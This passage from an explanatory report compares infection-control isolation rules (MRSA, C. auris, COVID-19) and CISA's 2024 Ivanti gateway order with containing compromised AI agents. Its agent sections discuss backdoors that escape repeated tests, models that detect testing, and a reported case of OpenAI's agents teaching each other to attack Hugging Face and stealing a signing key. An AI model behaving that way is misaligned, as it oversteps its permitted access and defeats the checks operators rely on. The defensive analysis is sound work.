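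Patients should share a room only if they carry the same organism, because a patient with MRSA and a patient with *C. auris* could each leave with both. CDC prefers to match patients on all their resistant organisms, but it lets hospitals group them by one especially dangerous organism and disregard the rest. The UK government's *Management of patients who test positive for C. auris (colonised or infected)*, updated in August 2025, advises hospitals to use test results, including those for other resistant organisms, to decide who can share.

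A cohort should also contain only confirmed cases. Putting a suspected patient with a 30% chance of being a carrier in a room with confirmed carriers exposes someone who is probably free of the microbe. If the chance of catching it there is 10%, the probability that the patient is a carrier rises to 37%. Any earlier negative swab is also out of date, because the patient has since been exposed. Housing suspected patients together is little better. In a room of four such patients, the chance that at least one is a carrier is 76%, assuming their risks are independent. Suspected patients therefore need single rooms more than confirmed carriers do.

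Some hospitals let carriers of resistant bacteria share rooms with non-carriers. Martin, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Contact precautions for MRSA and VRE*, surveyed 37 hospitals in a research network. Of these, 19% often or always let non-carriers share rooms with known MRSA or VRE carriers, and another 24% did so only when beds were short.

Forming a cohort can spread the microbe, because moving patients contaminates more rooms and exposes more people. CDC therefore suggests that cohorting may work best if patients are grouped when they are first assigned rooms. In a shared room, staff are supposed to treat each bed area as a separate room, with fresh gloves and cleaning cloths for each.

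In the best-known study of single rooms and cohorts, Cepeda and colleagues (2005) found no benefit. They studied the intensive care units of two London teaching hospitals for a year. Staff moved MRSA carriers into single rooms or cohorts during the first three months and the last three, and left most carriers in place during the middle six. According to the review *Antibiotic stewardship and horizontal infection control are more effective than screening*, 12% of previously negative patients acquired MRSA when staff moved carriers, compared with 10% when staff left them in place.

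The study is weak evidence against isolation in general. Staff cleaned their hands only 21% of the times they should have, so they could have carried MRSA in and out of the single rooms. Many carriers would also have spent three or four days on the open unit before their test results arrived. Even with these problems, the figures were compatible with a reduction in transmission of about 20%.

Other studies are more favourable. Infection Control Today's *Researchers Examine Isolation's Effect on MRSA Transmission* describes an intensive care study by Marshall and colleagues, which found that patients' risk of acquiring MRSA was 60% lower with rapid detection and isolation. *Improved ICU design reduces acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria* (Levin, Golovanevski and colleagues, 2011) followed a unit that moved from an open ward to single rooms. After the move, 3 of 62 patients (5%) acquired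 resistant organisms, a smaller share than in a neighbouring unit that stayed open-plan. That study was small and not randomised, but the same doctors covered both units, which makes the comparison fairer.

The evidence on cohort units is harder to interpret. The review *Re-evaluating patient isolation policies for musculoskeletal infections in orthopaedic practice* describes a hospital where new MRSA cases fell after it opened a cohort unit. After the unit closed, cases stayed below the level before it opened, so other measures probably explain part of the improvement.

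### Benefits and harms of contact precautions

Harris, Pineles and colleagues ran a randomised trial of gowns and gloves in 20 US intensive care units with 26,180 patients (*Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria*, 2013). In half the units, staff wore gowns and gloves for every patient. In the others, they followed usual practice and wore them only for known carriers. New cases of MRSA or VRE fell from 21.35 to 16.91 per 1,000 patient-days with universal gowns and gloves, and from 19.02 to 16.29 with usual practice. The difference between the two falls could easily have been due to chance.

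Counted separately, MRSA fell by an extra 2.98 cases per 1,000 patient-days with universal gowns and gloves, while VRE did not fall further. The MRSA result was a secondary one and only just reached statistical significance. Staff in the universal group also entered rooms less often and cleaned their hands more often on leaving (78% against 63%). *Strategies to prevent methicillin-resistant Staphylococcus aureus transmission and infection in acute-care hospitals*, a set of recommendations from US professional societies, notes that both changes may have contributed to the drop in MRSA. The trial tested whether to treat every patient as a possible carrier. It cannot show whether isolating known carriers helps, because both groups did that.

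Studies of hospitals that stopped isolating carriers address that question more directly. A 695-bed hospital in Pittsburgh dropped contact precautions for MRSA in December 2020. Karunakaran, Pless and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of discontinuation of contact precautions*, found that MRSA infections then fell from 4.22 to 2.98 per 10,000 patient-days. But patients can develop infections from bacteria they brought with them, which gowns cannot prevent, so the researchers compared the genomes of bacteria from different patients to find cases of transmission. They counted 7 in the eight months before the change and 11 in the twelve months after it. The rate per patient-day was about the same, but with so few cases, the true rate could have fallen by 70% or more than doubled.

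Huerta and colleagues compared two isolation policies in a 35-bed intensive care unit, which switched between them every two months. Under the standard policy, the unit isolated all patients with MRSA or VRE. Under the narrower one, it isolated only those with highly transmissible infections, such as pneumonia. Across 2,230 admissions, 13 hospital-acquired infections occurred under each policy. But among patients swabbed at both admission and discharge, 6.5% acquired MRSA under the narrower policy, compared with 3.0% under the standard one.

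The narrower policy may not have caused that difference, which would be a serious argument for isolation if it had. The policy spared only about one patient every two days from precautions, a small change to have doubled the rate. The researchers also collected swabs only in the second half of the trial, so the comparison rests on a single two-month period for each policy, and something else could have differed between those periods.

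The review *Update on infection prevention in the ICU* cites work by Evans and colleagues in which high-risk intensive care units had more MRSA infections after they dropped both screening and contact precautions. The result does not show which of the two changes mattered.

Hospitals have responded to this uncertainty differently for different microbes. In the survey by Martin and colleagues, 35% of hospitals had stopped routine precautions for MRSA by 2021, up from 7% in 2015, but none had stopped them for CRE. The reasoning behind the isolation rule, pL > C, could explain this difference. Doctors have few drugs for CRE, so preventing a transmission avoids more harm (L).

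The cost of isolation, C, includes harm to the isolated patient. *Safety of patients isolated for infection control* (Stelfox, Bates and Redelmeier, 2003) compared 150 patients isolated for MRSA with 300 similar patients who were not. Isolated patients had 31 adverse events per 1,000 days, against 15 for the others. Preventable events accounted for nearly all the difference, at 20 per 1,000 days against 3. Staff failed to record vital signs as ordered for 51% of isolated patients and 31% of the others. Deaths did not differ significantly.

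The pattern suggests neglect, since preventable events rose and other events did not. But the isolated patients may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure. The trial by Harris and colleagues avoided that problem and found no increase in adverse events. However, it tested gowns and gloves rather than confinement to a single room, and because the precautions in its universal group applied to every patient, none was more of a nuisance to visit than the others. Martin and colleagues cite one health system where non-infectious adverse events among MRSA and VRE carriers fell by 72% after it stopped isolating them. The size of the harm is uncertain, but there is enough evidence of it that hospitals should not isolate patients longer than necessary.

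### Criteria for release

The main US guidance on ending isolation is *Duration of Contact Precautions for Acute-Care Settings* (Banach, Bearman and colleagues, 2018), from the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America (SHEA). It sets out criteria for several organisms, including CRE and bacteria that make ESBL, an enzyme that breaks down many common antibiotics. The table combines these criteria with CDC's current advice on *C. auris*.

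| Organism | Negative tests for release | Other conditions | Longer isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA | 1–3 cultures, usually from the nose; best number and spacing unclear | No antibiotics that act on MRSA | Patients with chronic wounds or from long-term care; hospitals often wait at least 6 months |
| VRE | 1–3 stool or rectal cultures, at least a week apart | End of treatment for the infection | Patients with very weak immunity or on broad-spectrum antibiotics that do not act on VRE; high-risk units |
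| ESBL producers and most CRE | At least 2 rectal swabs in a row, at least a week apart | 6 months since the last positive; no suspected infection; no broad-spectrum antibiotics | The whole of the hospital stay in which the first positive occurs |
| CRE that make carbapenem-destroying enzymes, and related bacteria that few drugs can treat | No number is enough | None | Indefinite |
| *C. auris* | No number is enough | None | Every inpatient stay |

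Where MRSA or VRE is uncommon and there is no outbreak, Banach and colleagues also allow a hospital to isolate only patients with active infections and to end precautions at discharge. The hospital then has to watch its infection rates and return to testing if they rise.

The number of negative tests that hospitals require before release is based on little evidence. *Patient Isolation Precautions*, a review, traces the rule of three weekly negative tests to a 1995 document based mostly on expert opinion. Banach and colleagues surveyed hospitals in 2016 and found that, among those that answered for MRSA, 39% required three negative tests, 31% required two and 18% required one. SHEA still lists the guidance by Banach and colleagues as current, and its *Town Hall Slides* from August 2026 describe hospitals' release protocols as still highly variable.

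Antibiotics affect test results in two ways. A drug that acts on the microbe can reduce it to a level that a swab misses without eliminating it. A broad-spectrum drug that does not act on the microbe can kill its competitors in the gut and let it grow back. Banach and colleagues cite a study of patients who had met the standard of three negative VRE cultures. Among those who took antibiotics in the following year, 62% tested positive again. The Dutch guideline requires a patient to be off antibiotics for 48 hours before a test counts, while the Pittsburgh hospital required seven days.

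Waiting six months helps because many people stop carrying these bacteria without treatment. In studies that Banach and colleagues reviewed, the median time to lose MRSA was seven to nine months, and one analysis estimated that half of VRE carriers were clear after 25 weeks. *C. auris* lasts longer. CDC reports that some patients carried it for more than four years and that swabs alternated between negative and positive. In one study CDC cites, more than half of the patients who tested negative after a positive result later tested positive again. CDC therefore advises against retesting known carriers. The New Jersey Department of Health's *Candida (Candidozyma) auris Infection Prevention & Control Recommendations for Acute Care Settings* (2026) extends precautions to all of a carrier's future admissions.

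A release rule also needs someone to apply it. Banach and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which patients with a history of MRSA could leave isolation after three negative swabs. Fewer than 10% of patients completed all three swabs when the usual clinicians had to order them, compared with 74% when research staff arranged them. Some patients in the first group presumably stayed isolated only because nobody had taken the swabs.

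### What repeated negative tests establish

Let p be the probability that a patient is a carrier before testing, s the sensitivity of each test, and n the number of negative results. If false positives are negligible and the tests are independent, the probability that the patient is still a carrier is

p(1 − s)ⁿ / (p(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − p).

If 300 of 1,000 patients are carriers (p = 0.3) and each test detects 70% of carriers (s = 0.7), the first test misses 90 carriers. All 700 non-carriers also test negative, so 90 of the 790 patients with a negative result are carriers (11.4%). A second test misses 27 of those 90, which lowers the share of carriers among patients who still test negative to 3.7%. A third leaves about 8 carriers among 708 such patients, or 1.1%.

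The starting probability matters as much as the number of tests. A suspect with a 5% chance of being a carrier has a 1.6% chance after one negative test. A recently confirmed carrier might start at 90% and would still be at 19.5% after three independent negatives. The Dutch guideline similarly allows a suspect to be released after one set of negative cultures, but requires two sets at least a year apart for a confirmed carrier of VRE or of bacteria that destroy carbapenems.

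The calculation holds only if the tests are independent, meaning that a carrier missed by the first test is as likely as any other carrier to test positive on the second. If all three tests miss the same 90 carriers, the second and third add nothing and the probability stays at 11.4%. That is ten times the figure for independent tests, and a hospital would not know from three negative results which figure applied.

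Repeated nose swabs probably miss some of the same MRSA carriers each time. Banach and colleagues cite a review of 23 studies, which estimated that also swabbing other body sites, such as the throat and groin, raised detection by more than a third compared with swabbing the nose alone. Nose swabs therefore miss roughly a quarter of carriers. Suppose that this quarter never have MRSA in the nose and that a nose swab detects 84% of the rest, the sensitivity of culture in one study. If a patient had a 30% chance of being a carrier before testing (p = 0.3), the chance after three negative nose swabs is still 9.8%. More nose swabs cannot bring it below 9.7%, but a throat or groin swab might.

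A test can look more accurate than it is if researchers compare it with tests that miss the same cases. In the trial of three-swab release, the first nose swab, tested for MRSA's genetic material, had a negative predictive value of 97%, meaning that 97% of patients with a negative first result were also negative on three nose cultures, the standard for comparison. A patient with MRSA only in the throat would therefore have counted as a correct negative.

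Following patients after release is a better check. For VRE, Banach and colleagues report one study in which 35 of 37 patients stayed negative after three negative cultures, and another in which 5 of 21 became positive again. *A Risk-Based Isolation Strategy for MDR-Endemic Facilities with Limited Resources*, a review, cites recurrence within a year in 20% of patients who had tested negative for MRSA and 26% of those who seemed to have cleared CRE.

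Some of those patients may have caught the microbe again, so recurrence may overstate how many infections the tests missed. But in a study of CRE patients who tested positive again after apparently clearing it, 30 of 36 had the same CRE as before. That fits a missed infection better than a new one, although a patient could also have caught the same strain twice. The rules on spacing, antibiotics and body sites all make it less likely that several swabs will miss the microbe for the same reason. A week between swabs gives the microbe time to return to detectable levels, and stopping antibiotics removes one possible cause of false negatives on every swab.

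### What carries over to software agents

CDC's definition of a contact is easy to apply to the hypothetical company's purchasing agent. The other five agents shared its folder and message channel, much as patients share a room and equipment. An agent that opened the folder after the purchasing agent went offline is also a contact, like a patient admitted to the unit after a carrier has left. The company should check all five, including any that seem to be working normally, because an agent can pass on a malicious message without acting on it, as a healthy carrier can spread MRSA.

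Cohorting is much less useful for agents. Hospitals do it because they have too few rooms and cannot stop caring for their patients, but a company can pause its agents or give each one its own sandbox. Grouping confirmed cases may also be more dangerous with agents than with MRSA patients, because agents can learn harmful behavior from each other. OpenAI's agents, for example, used a shared message board to teach one another how to attack Hugging Face.

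Unlike a hospital, an operator can also delete the suspect and rebuild it. A patient with *C. auris* may face precautions at every hospital stay for years because there is no known way to remove the yeast. A company that replaces the purchasing agent's memory does not have to prove that the old copy was clean. Waiting alone does not fix an agent, though, because a hidden instruction or a backdoor does not clear up by itself the way VRE often does.

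The company could run the same test on 1,000 copies of the purchasing agent in an afternoon, but the results would not be independent. If the model has a backdoor that responds to one phrase, and the test does not contain that phrase, all 1,000 copies will pass, just as repeated nose swabs can miss MRSA in a patient's throat. Varying the tasks and inspecting the agent's memory and files would be more like swabbing other parts of the body, but unlike bacteria, a model may detect that it is being tested.

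Copies of one model can also all be faulty at once. If each of six unrelated patients has a 5% chance of being a carrier, the chance that all six are is about 1 in 64 million. If six agents run on one model that has a 5% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that all six contain it is also 5%. A positive test on any one of them is therefore enough reason to isolate the other five. A negative test is evidence about the shared weights, but each agent's memory, credentials and files need separate checks.

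An agent that passes a test with its commercial safeguards on may fail once they are turned off, just as a patient who tests negative while taking antibiotics may test positive after stopping them.

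## COVID-19: ending isolation by negative test or by elapsed time

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, CDC used repeated negative tests to decide when patients could leave isolation, much as hospitals do for some resistant bacteria. Within about five months, it had replaced that rule with a waiting period for most patients, because tests kept detecting traces of the virus, SARS-CoV-2, in people who no longer seemed able to infect anyone.

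The test was PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of the virus's genetic material (RNA) until there is enough to detect. PCR is very sensitive, but it cannot distinguish working virus from leftover fragments. To do that, a laboratory must put the sample on living cells and see whether the virus multiplies. Singanayagam, Patel and colleagues (2020) note in *Duration of infectiousness and correlation with RT-PCR cycle threshold values* that few laboratories can run such cultures and that the results come too late to guide public health decisions. But researchers could culture samples from a few hundred patients to learn how long people usually stay infectious, and CDC could use the answer to set a rule for everyone else.

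### From four negative swabs to ten days

CDC's *Interim Guidance for Discontinuation of Transmission-Based Precautions and Disposition of Hospitalized Patients* (2020), revised on 11 February, set three conditions for ending isolation. The patient's fever had to be gone without medication, other symptoms had to be improving, and two rounds of PCR tests at least 24 hours apart had to be negative. Each round included a throat swab and a swab from the back of the nose, so a patient needed four negative results. CDC had little information about the new virus and relied partly on what it knew about the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS.

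CDC's *Discontinuation of Home Isolation for Persons with COVID-19* (2020), updated on 16 March, required only one swab per round of testing. It also let people recovering at home leave isolation without a test once seven days had passed since their symptoms began and three days since they recovered. The test-based rule remained an option for places with ample supplies and laboratory capacity, so the first time-based rule was partly a response to scarce tests.

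On 3 May 2020, CDC extended the isolation period from seven days to ten. The memo behind that decision, *Symptom-Based Strategy to Discontinue Isolation for Persons with COVID-19* (2020), includes culture results from 14 US patients. The chance of growing virus from a sample fell to 50% on the fourth day after symptoms began and 20% on the eighth, and it approached zero after the ninth. PCR tests stayed positive for much longer. In a study of 56 patients that the memo cites, 66% still tested positive in the third week and 32% in the fourth.

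On 17 July, CDC revised its *Overview of Testing for SARS-CoV-2* (2020) to end test-based release from isolation except in rare situations. Three days later, CDC's *Discontinuation of Isolation for Persons with COVID-19 Not in Healthcare Settings* (2020) made the same change for people at home. Most could leave isolation ten days after their symptoms began if they had gone 24 hours without fever and their other symptoms had improved. Severely ill patients might need up to 20 days.

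CDC's *Duration of Isolation and Precautions for Adults with COVID-19* explains the July change, and its strongest evidence came from South Korea. Health officials there investigated 285 people who had recovered, had two negative PCR tests and then tested positive again. They traced 790 contacts and found no infections attributable to these people. They also tried to grow virus from 108 of the 285, without success. The contact tracing is especially useful because it measured transmission itself, which isolation is meant to prevent. CDC also cites a tracing study in which household and hospital contacts did not become infected if their exposure began six or more days after the patient fell ill.

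### How reliable the ten-day limit was

CDC concluded in July that people with mild to moderate illness "remain infectious no longer than 10 days". Early studies supported this. For example, Wölfel and colleagues (2020) found no infectious virus in mildly ill patients more than eight days after symptoms began. But as the review *Understanding viral shedding of severe acute respiratory coronavirus virus 2 (SARS-CoV-2)* points out, researchers studying mild illness did not consistently repeat viral cultures, so they could have missed infectious virus later in the illness.

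Singanayagam and colleagues then published a larger study of 324 samples from 253 people in England, most of whom were not severely ill. Using a statistical model, they estimated a 6% chance that a sample taken ten days after symptoms began would grow virus in culture (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 31.2%), but six of the 23 samples actually taken on day 10 did. The modelled chance fell to 0.7% by day 12, so ten days was a reasonable limit but a less definite one than CDC's wording suggested. A positive culture also doesn't prove that a person would infect anyone, because nobody knew how much virus that took.

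Severely ill patients stayed infectious for longer. *Duration and key determinants of infectious virus shedding in hospitalized patients* (van Kampen, van de Vijver and colleagues, 2021) reports cultures of 690 samples from 129 patients at a Dutch hospital, 89 of them in intensive care. Samples from 23 patients grew virus, and these patients shed infectious virus for a median of 8 days after symptoms began and a maximum of 20. The chance of a positive culture did not fall to 5% until day 15.

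Even 20 days of isolation can be too short for people with weakened immune systems. *A Systematic Review of Prolonged SARS‐CoV‐2 Shedding in Immunocompromised Persons* (Christofferson, Giovanni and colleagues, 2025) examined 183 such patients. Among those with cultured samples, live virus lasted a median of 60.5 days after symptoms began and a maximum of 238. Some patients had live virus without symptoms. *Molecular Characterization of Persistent SARS-CoV-2 Infections in Immunocompromised Patients* describes one woman whose infection apparently lasted four years.

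These cases show how long an infection can last but not how often infections last that long, since the review included only patients who still tested positive after 20 days. Raglow, Surie and colleagues (2023), in *A Prospective Evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 Shedding and Evolution in Immunocompromised Hosts*, avoided that problem by following 150 immunocompromised adults from early in their infections. After 21 days or more, 11 of them (7%) still had live virus and 37 (25%) still had positive PCR tests. A fixed 20-day rule would have released about one in 14 too soon. A PCR rule would have kept roughly 26 people isolated unnecessarily, but that may be justified for this group. CDC kept testing for them and, according to Christofferson and colleagues, recommended at least 20 days of isolation, with repeated tests and a specialist's advice on when to end it.

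### Better tests of infectiousness

PCR failed as a release test, but another kind of test might have worked. In *Duration of viral infectiousness and correlation with symptoms and diagnostic testing*, Drain, Dalmat and colleagues (2023) repeatedly tested 95 unvaccinated adults who were not in hospital. They compared PCR and culture with a test for nucleocapsid antigen, a protein that surrounds the virus's RNA.

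Participants made 71 visits with complete results between six and ten days after their symptoms began. Live virus grew from the samples taken at 29 visits and not from those taken at the other 42. PCR was negative at only 3 of those 42 visits, so a PCR rule would have kept nearly all the uninfectious people in isolation. The antigen test was negative at 15 of the 42 and positive at all 29 visits where virus grew, so at this stage an antigen rule would have released more people than a PCR rule without releasing anyone whose sample grew virus.

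The antigen test did much worse later in the illness. Between days 11 and 15, culture found live virus at 8 of 96 visits, and the antigen test missed it at 7 of those 8. The numbers are small, and the two tests used different swabs, but the drop suggests that a test's sensitivity may not stay the same throughout an illness. Symptoms were no substitute for the test, because Drain and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and live virus in the first two weeks. Most of the protection from CDC's rule therefore probably came from the count of days.

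PCR could have been more useful if doctors had considered how much viral RNA it found, not just whether the result was positive or negative. Van Kampen and colleagues estimated that a sample with fewer than about 4.3 million copies of viral RNA per millilitre had less than a 5% chance of growing virus. A cutoff would still have been imperfect, because Singanayagam and colleagues grew virus from 5 of the 60 samples with the least RNA, and CDC warned that its own measurements did not carry over to other laboratories.

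### Quarantine after exposure

People who had been exposed had to quarantine for 14 days, the upper end of estimates of the incubation period. CDC acknowledged that a person with a confirmed infection could leave isolation before someone who had only been exposed could leave quarantine. This was possible because the ten days of isolation were counted from the start of symptoms, while the 14 days had to allow time after exposure for an illness to appear.

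CDC's *Options to Reduce Quarantine for Contacts of Persons with SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, published in December 2020, added two shorter options for people without symptoms: leaving quarantine after day 10 without a test, or after day 7 with a negative test from the last 48 hours. Both required people to keep watching for symptoms and wearing masks through day 14. CDC put the remaining risk at about 1% for the first option (upper limit about 10%) and about 5% for the second (upper limit about 12%).

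Those figures came from a model of how likely an infected person is to infect others on each day after infection. The model used published data on PCR's accuracy and assumed that antigen tests detect 70% of infections and that people are checked daily for symptoms. The table gives the share of an infected person's total transmission that would happen after release, with the range in brackets.

| Condition for release | After day 7 | After day 10 | After day 14 |
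|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10.7% (10.3–22.1%) | 1.4% (0.1–10.6%) | 0.1% (0.0–3.0%) |
| Negative antigen test | 5.5% (3.1–11.9%) | 1.1% (0.1–9.5%) | 0.1% (0.0–2.9%) |
| Negative PCR test | 4.0% (2.3–8.6%) | 0.3% (0.0–2.4%) | 0.0% (0.0–1.2%) |

The percentages apply only to people who were infected. Suppose 100 of 1,000 exposed people are infected and, without quarantine, each would infect one other person. Releasing all 1,000 after day 10 without a test would lead to about 1.4 new infections. Releasing those with a negative antigen test after day 7 would lead to 5.5. If only 10 of the 1,000 were infected, both numbers would be a tenth as large. Unpublished University of Utah estimates cited by CDC also show risk rising with the share of people infected. For a day-7 release with a test that detects 90% of infections, the remaining risk was 0.25% where 1% of the community was infected and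 1.38% where 5% was.

The model also had to count from the day of infection, which people rarely know. In practice, quarantine ran from the last possible exposure, which would usually make it longer, and therefore safer, than the model assumed.

CDC accepted some extra risk partly because it hoped more people would comply with a shorter quarantine. It also worried that the prospect of 14 days at home discouraged patients from naming their contacts. A small rise in compliance would offset the extra risk. If 60% of exposed people complete 14 days and the rest ignore the rule, a ten-day quarantine prevents as many infections once about 61% complete it, or about 65% at the upper end of both risk ranges. CDC did not know whether compliance would rise and asked health departments to collect data on it.

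### Later changes

The agency later shortened its rules for the general public. In December 2021 it cut isolation for most people to five days, followed by five days of wearing a mask around others. In August 2022 it stopped recommending quarantine after exposure. In March 2024 it replaced the five-day minimum with advice to stay home until symptoms have been improving, and any fever has been gone, for at least 24 hours. It also advised taking extra precautions, such as wearing a mask, for the next five days. Health-care settings have separate rules.

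The culture evidence alone would not justify these changes. Oordt-Speets, Spinardi and colleagues (2024), in *Duration of SARS-CoV-2 shedding*, reviewed studies from after vaccines arrived and found that 44–50% of cultures were positive up to day 5, 28% on day 7 and 11% on day 9. Many people therefore left isolation with live virus. The better argument is that vaccines, treatments and earlier infections had made severe illness rarer. In the reconnection rule's terms, L had fallen, so a higher probability of releasing an infectious person became acceptable.

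### What a time rule for agents would need

The CDC could let patients end isolation after a set time because most recover without treatment, their symptoms give a rough starting date, and researchers had measured how long live virus lasts. Operators of AI agents have no comparable data. To collect it, they would need many compromised agents with known starting dates and a way to tell when each had stopped being dangerous. They would also need to repeat the measurements when models or attacks changed, and to identify agents that need longer isolation, as immunocompromised patients do.

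Some parts of a compromise do expire. If an attacker steals a token that lasts 12 hours from the hypothetical purchasing agent and cannot renew it, the company can wait for it to expire. OpenAI's agents had stolen the signing key and could make new tokens, so waiting for the old ones to expire would have achieved nothing.

Operators also have to distinguish harmless traces of an attack from text that can still influence an agent. A scan of the company's systems might find the malicious supplier's quote in a locked archive that no agent can read. Keeping the purchasing agent offline for that reason would repeat the mistake of the PCR rule. But unlike the RNA fragments in a recovered patient, text in the agent's own notes can take effect again whenever the agent reads it. The closest equivalent to a viral culture would be to give the suspect text to a sealed copy of the agent, with imitation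 tools, and see whether the copy tries to change any bank details. A negative result would not be conclusive, because an instruction may need circumstances that the sealed copy never meets. Van Kampen and colleagues note a similar limit in viral culture, where growing the virus depends on which cells the laboratory uses.

For the same reason, a period without incident is poor evidence that an agent is free of a fault that needs a trigger, such as a backdoor. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the purchasing agent has such a fault, and that the trigger appears at random in ordinary mail about once every 90 days. If the agent works normally for 14 days, the probability falls only to 4.3%. Reaching the 0.4% threshold from the earlier reconnection example would take about 232 days. If the agent is instead quarantined without mail, the trigger cannot arrive, and the probability stays at 5% however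 long the quarantine lasts.

To save time, the company could replay eight months of old mail to a sealed copy of the agent in an afternoon. This would help if the trigger has appeared in suppliers' mail before, but not if it is a phrase the attacker plans to send later.

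## The US order to disconnect Ivanti network gateways in 2024

Cybersecurity teams often rebuild a compromised computer from a trusted copy and replace its passwords and keys rather than try to prove that it is clean. In early 2024 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, required federal civilian agencies to do this for two gateway products from the software company Ivanti. Connect Secure lets staff log in to an internal network from outside, and Policy Secure controls which devices may join a network. CISA gave agencies about two days to disconnect all of these gateways and set conditions for reconnecting them.

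### Contain, eradicate and recover

Containment stops an intruder from spreading or doing more harm. Eradication removes the intruder's software, accounts, keys and ways back in, and recovery returns the systems to service. NIST described this sequence in its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61). Revision 2, from 2012, gave six criteria for choosing a containment strategy:

- the potential damage and theft
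- the need to preserve evidence
- the need to keep services available
- the time and resources the strategy would take
- how fully it would contain the intruder
- how long it would stay in place

Most of these factors fit the isolation rule, pL > C. The potential damage and the strategy's effectiveness determine how much harm isolation would prevent (L). Lost service, staff time and duration determine the burden of isolating (C). Evidence matters more for the later decision to reconnect, because an organisation that destroys it may never learn when the intruder arrived or which passwords they took.

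Revision 3 replaced this guide in April 2025. NIST reorganised its advice around the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), so that incident response became part of everyday risk management. Revision 3 leaves most detailed procedures to other documents, but it recommends checking that backups are sound before restoring from them and verifying restored systems before declaring operations back to normal.

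CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which follow revision 2, give federal civilian agencies a more detailed procedure. Before eradication, an agency should account for every way the intruder could get back in, contain the intruder's activity and collect all the evidence. It then reinstalls affected systems, often from "gold" copies prepared in advance, and resets the passwords of compromised accounts. If the intruder used a rootkit, which hides malware deep inside a system, the agency must also rebuild the hardware.

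The agency next watches for the intruder's return. If it finds new activity, it resumes investigating. Otherwise, it reconnects the rebuilt systems, tests them along with their security controls, and keeps monitoring. To close the incident, it must send CISA a completed checklist and a report, and CISA can ask for logs or order more work. CISA's review gives the agency a second opinion, but the playbooks do not require that review before systems go back online.

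### The decision to disconnect every gateway

The security firm Volexity first noticed the Ivanti attacks in early December 2023, when it detected suspicious movement inside a customer's network. On 10 January 2024 it reported two flaws that together let an attacker run commands on a gateway without logging in. According to CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024), intruders used the flaws to steal passwords and install web shells, small programs on a web server that run commands sent over the internet. Some then took over the victim's whole domain, the system that controls accounts and access across an organisation.

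On 19 January CISA (2024) issued Emergency Directive 24-01, which required agencies to apply Ivanti's temporary fixes, report signs of compromise and remove any compromised gateway. This approach depended on the fixes working and on agencies being able to tell which gateways were compromised, and both assumptions soon failed. *Cutting Edge, Part 3* (Lin, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a report from the security firm Mandiant, found that by 19 January attackers were already using another flaw to get around the temporary fix Ivanti had released on 10 January.

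CISA changed its rule for isolation on 31 January, when *Supplemental Direction V1* required agencies to disconnect all their Connect Secure and Policy Secure gateways by 11:59 p.m. on 2 February, whether or not they had found anything wrong. CISA explained that some attackers were evading detection and had hidden enough traces of their activity to make Ivanti's integrity checker, which looks for altered files, less effective.

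The isolation rule supports this change. Without a reliable test, an agency could not tell which gateways were more likely to be compromised, so it had to use a similar p for all of them. L was large because a gateway could give an intruder access to the whole domain. Staff might lose their usual way to work remotely, but this disruption was temporary if the agency could rebuild.

Disconnection would not stop an intruder who had already moved further into the network. CISA therefore told agencies to keep searching any system recently connected to a gateway for signs of intrusion, to monitor login services and to audit accounts with special privileges.

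### The conditions for reconnection

The order let agencies return a gateway to service after they had reset it, rebuilt it and replaced its secrets. A separate requirement covered domain accounts linked to the gateway.

| Step | What it removes | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Factory reset | Web shells and altered files in the running system | Malware in the part of the disk that the reset relies on |
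| Rebuild on a supported version | Flaws that Ivanti has fixed | Flaws that nobody has reported yet |
| Export of settings before the reset, and reimport afterwards | Nothing; it saves the work of setting up the gateway again | Harmful changes to the settings |
| New certificates, keys and passwords for the gateway | Access with secrets copied from the gateway | Stolen passwords for other systems |
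| Reset of linked domain accounts | Access with stolen staff or administrator passwords | Extra accounts that the intruder created |

The gateway's own secrets included its administrator password, the keys that other software used to connect to it, and the password of every local user. Agencies also had to assume that intruders had the passwords for domain accounts. This meant resetting on-site passwords twice and revoking Kerberos tickets and cloud tokens, which keep a user logged in without re-entering the password. Changing a password may not shut out an intruder who already holds a valid ticket. Agencies also had to disable devices registered in the cloud, which revoked the tokens stored on them.

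CISA later showed in a laboratory why the replacement had to be so broad. Its researchers broke into a test gateway and recovered a domain administrator's password, which the gateway had saved during setup. They also recovered the passwords of users who were logged in and, from database backups on the device, those of users who had logged in earlier. An agency that replaced only the passwords in use on the day of the attack would have missed some that the intruder could read.

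It made sense to issue new secrets after the rebuild, because attackers had altered the login page on some gateways to send them every password that users typed. A new password typed into such a gateway before the rebuild would have gone to the attackers as well.

Agencies could reconnect a gateway as soon as they had completed the other steps, but they had until 1 March, four weeks after the disconnection deadline, to reset the linked domain accounts. The deadline may have been later because resetting every affected account in a large agency takes time. Before the reset, an intruder with a stolen staff password might have logged in through a clean gateway. An agency could have avoided this risk by keeping each gateway offline until it had reset the accounts that used it.

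Agencies had to report their progress to CISA by 5 February and again by 1 March, but they did not need its approval to reconnect. CISA could still order agencies to do more work, whereas a company that wants to reconnect to outside partners has to offer proof those partners will accept.

Agencies followed the same steps for every gateway, whether or not it had been compromised. They did not have to prove that a gateway had never been compromised, nor did it have to pass a scan by the integrity checker. This spared agencies from diagnosing each device, but it relied on the reset working and on the new software having no serious flaws.

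On 8 February Ivanti reported another vulnerability, which affected some of the versions that agencies had just installed. The next day, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V2* gave agencies until 12 February to update the gateways they had returned to service. It also required them to install later fixes for the flaws covered by the order within 48 hours of release. Rebuilding a system doesn't protect it from flaws in its new software, so clearance has to include a way to withdraw or update the system when someone finds another flaw.

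### What the integrity checker missed

Ivanti's integrity checker compared the files on a gateway with those that should have been there. One version ran on the gateway, every two hours by default, and customers could also run an external version. In its advisory of 29 February, CISA reported that both had failed during real investigations. Its investigators found web shells on gateways where the checker had reported no mismatched files. Intruders had also overwritten files, changed timestamps and restored the system to an apparently clean state.

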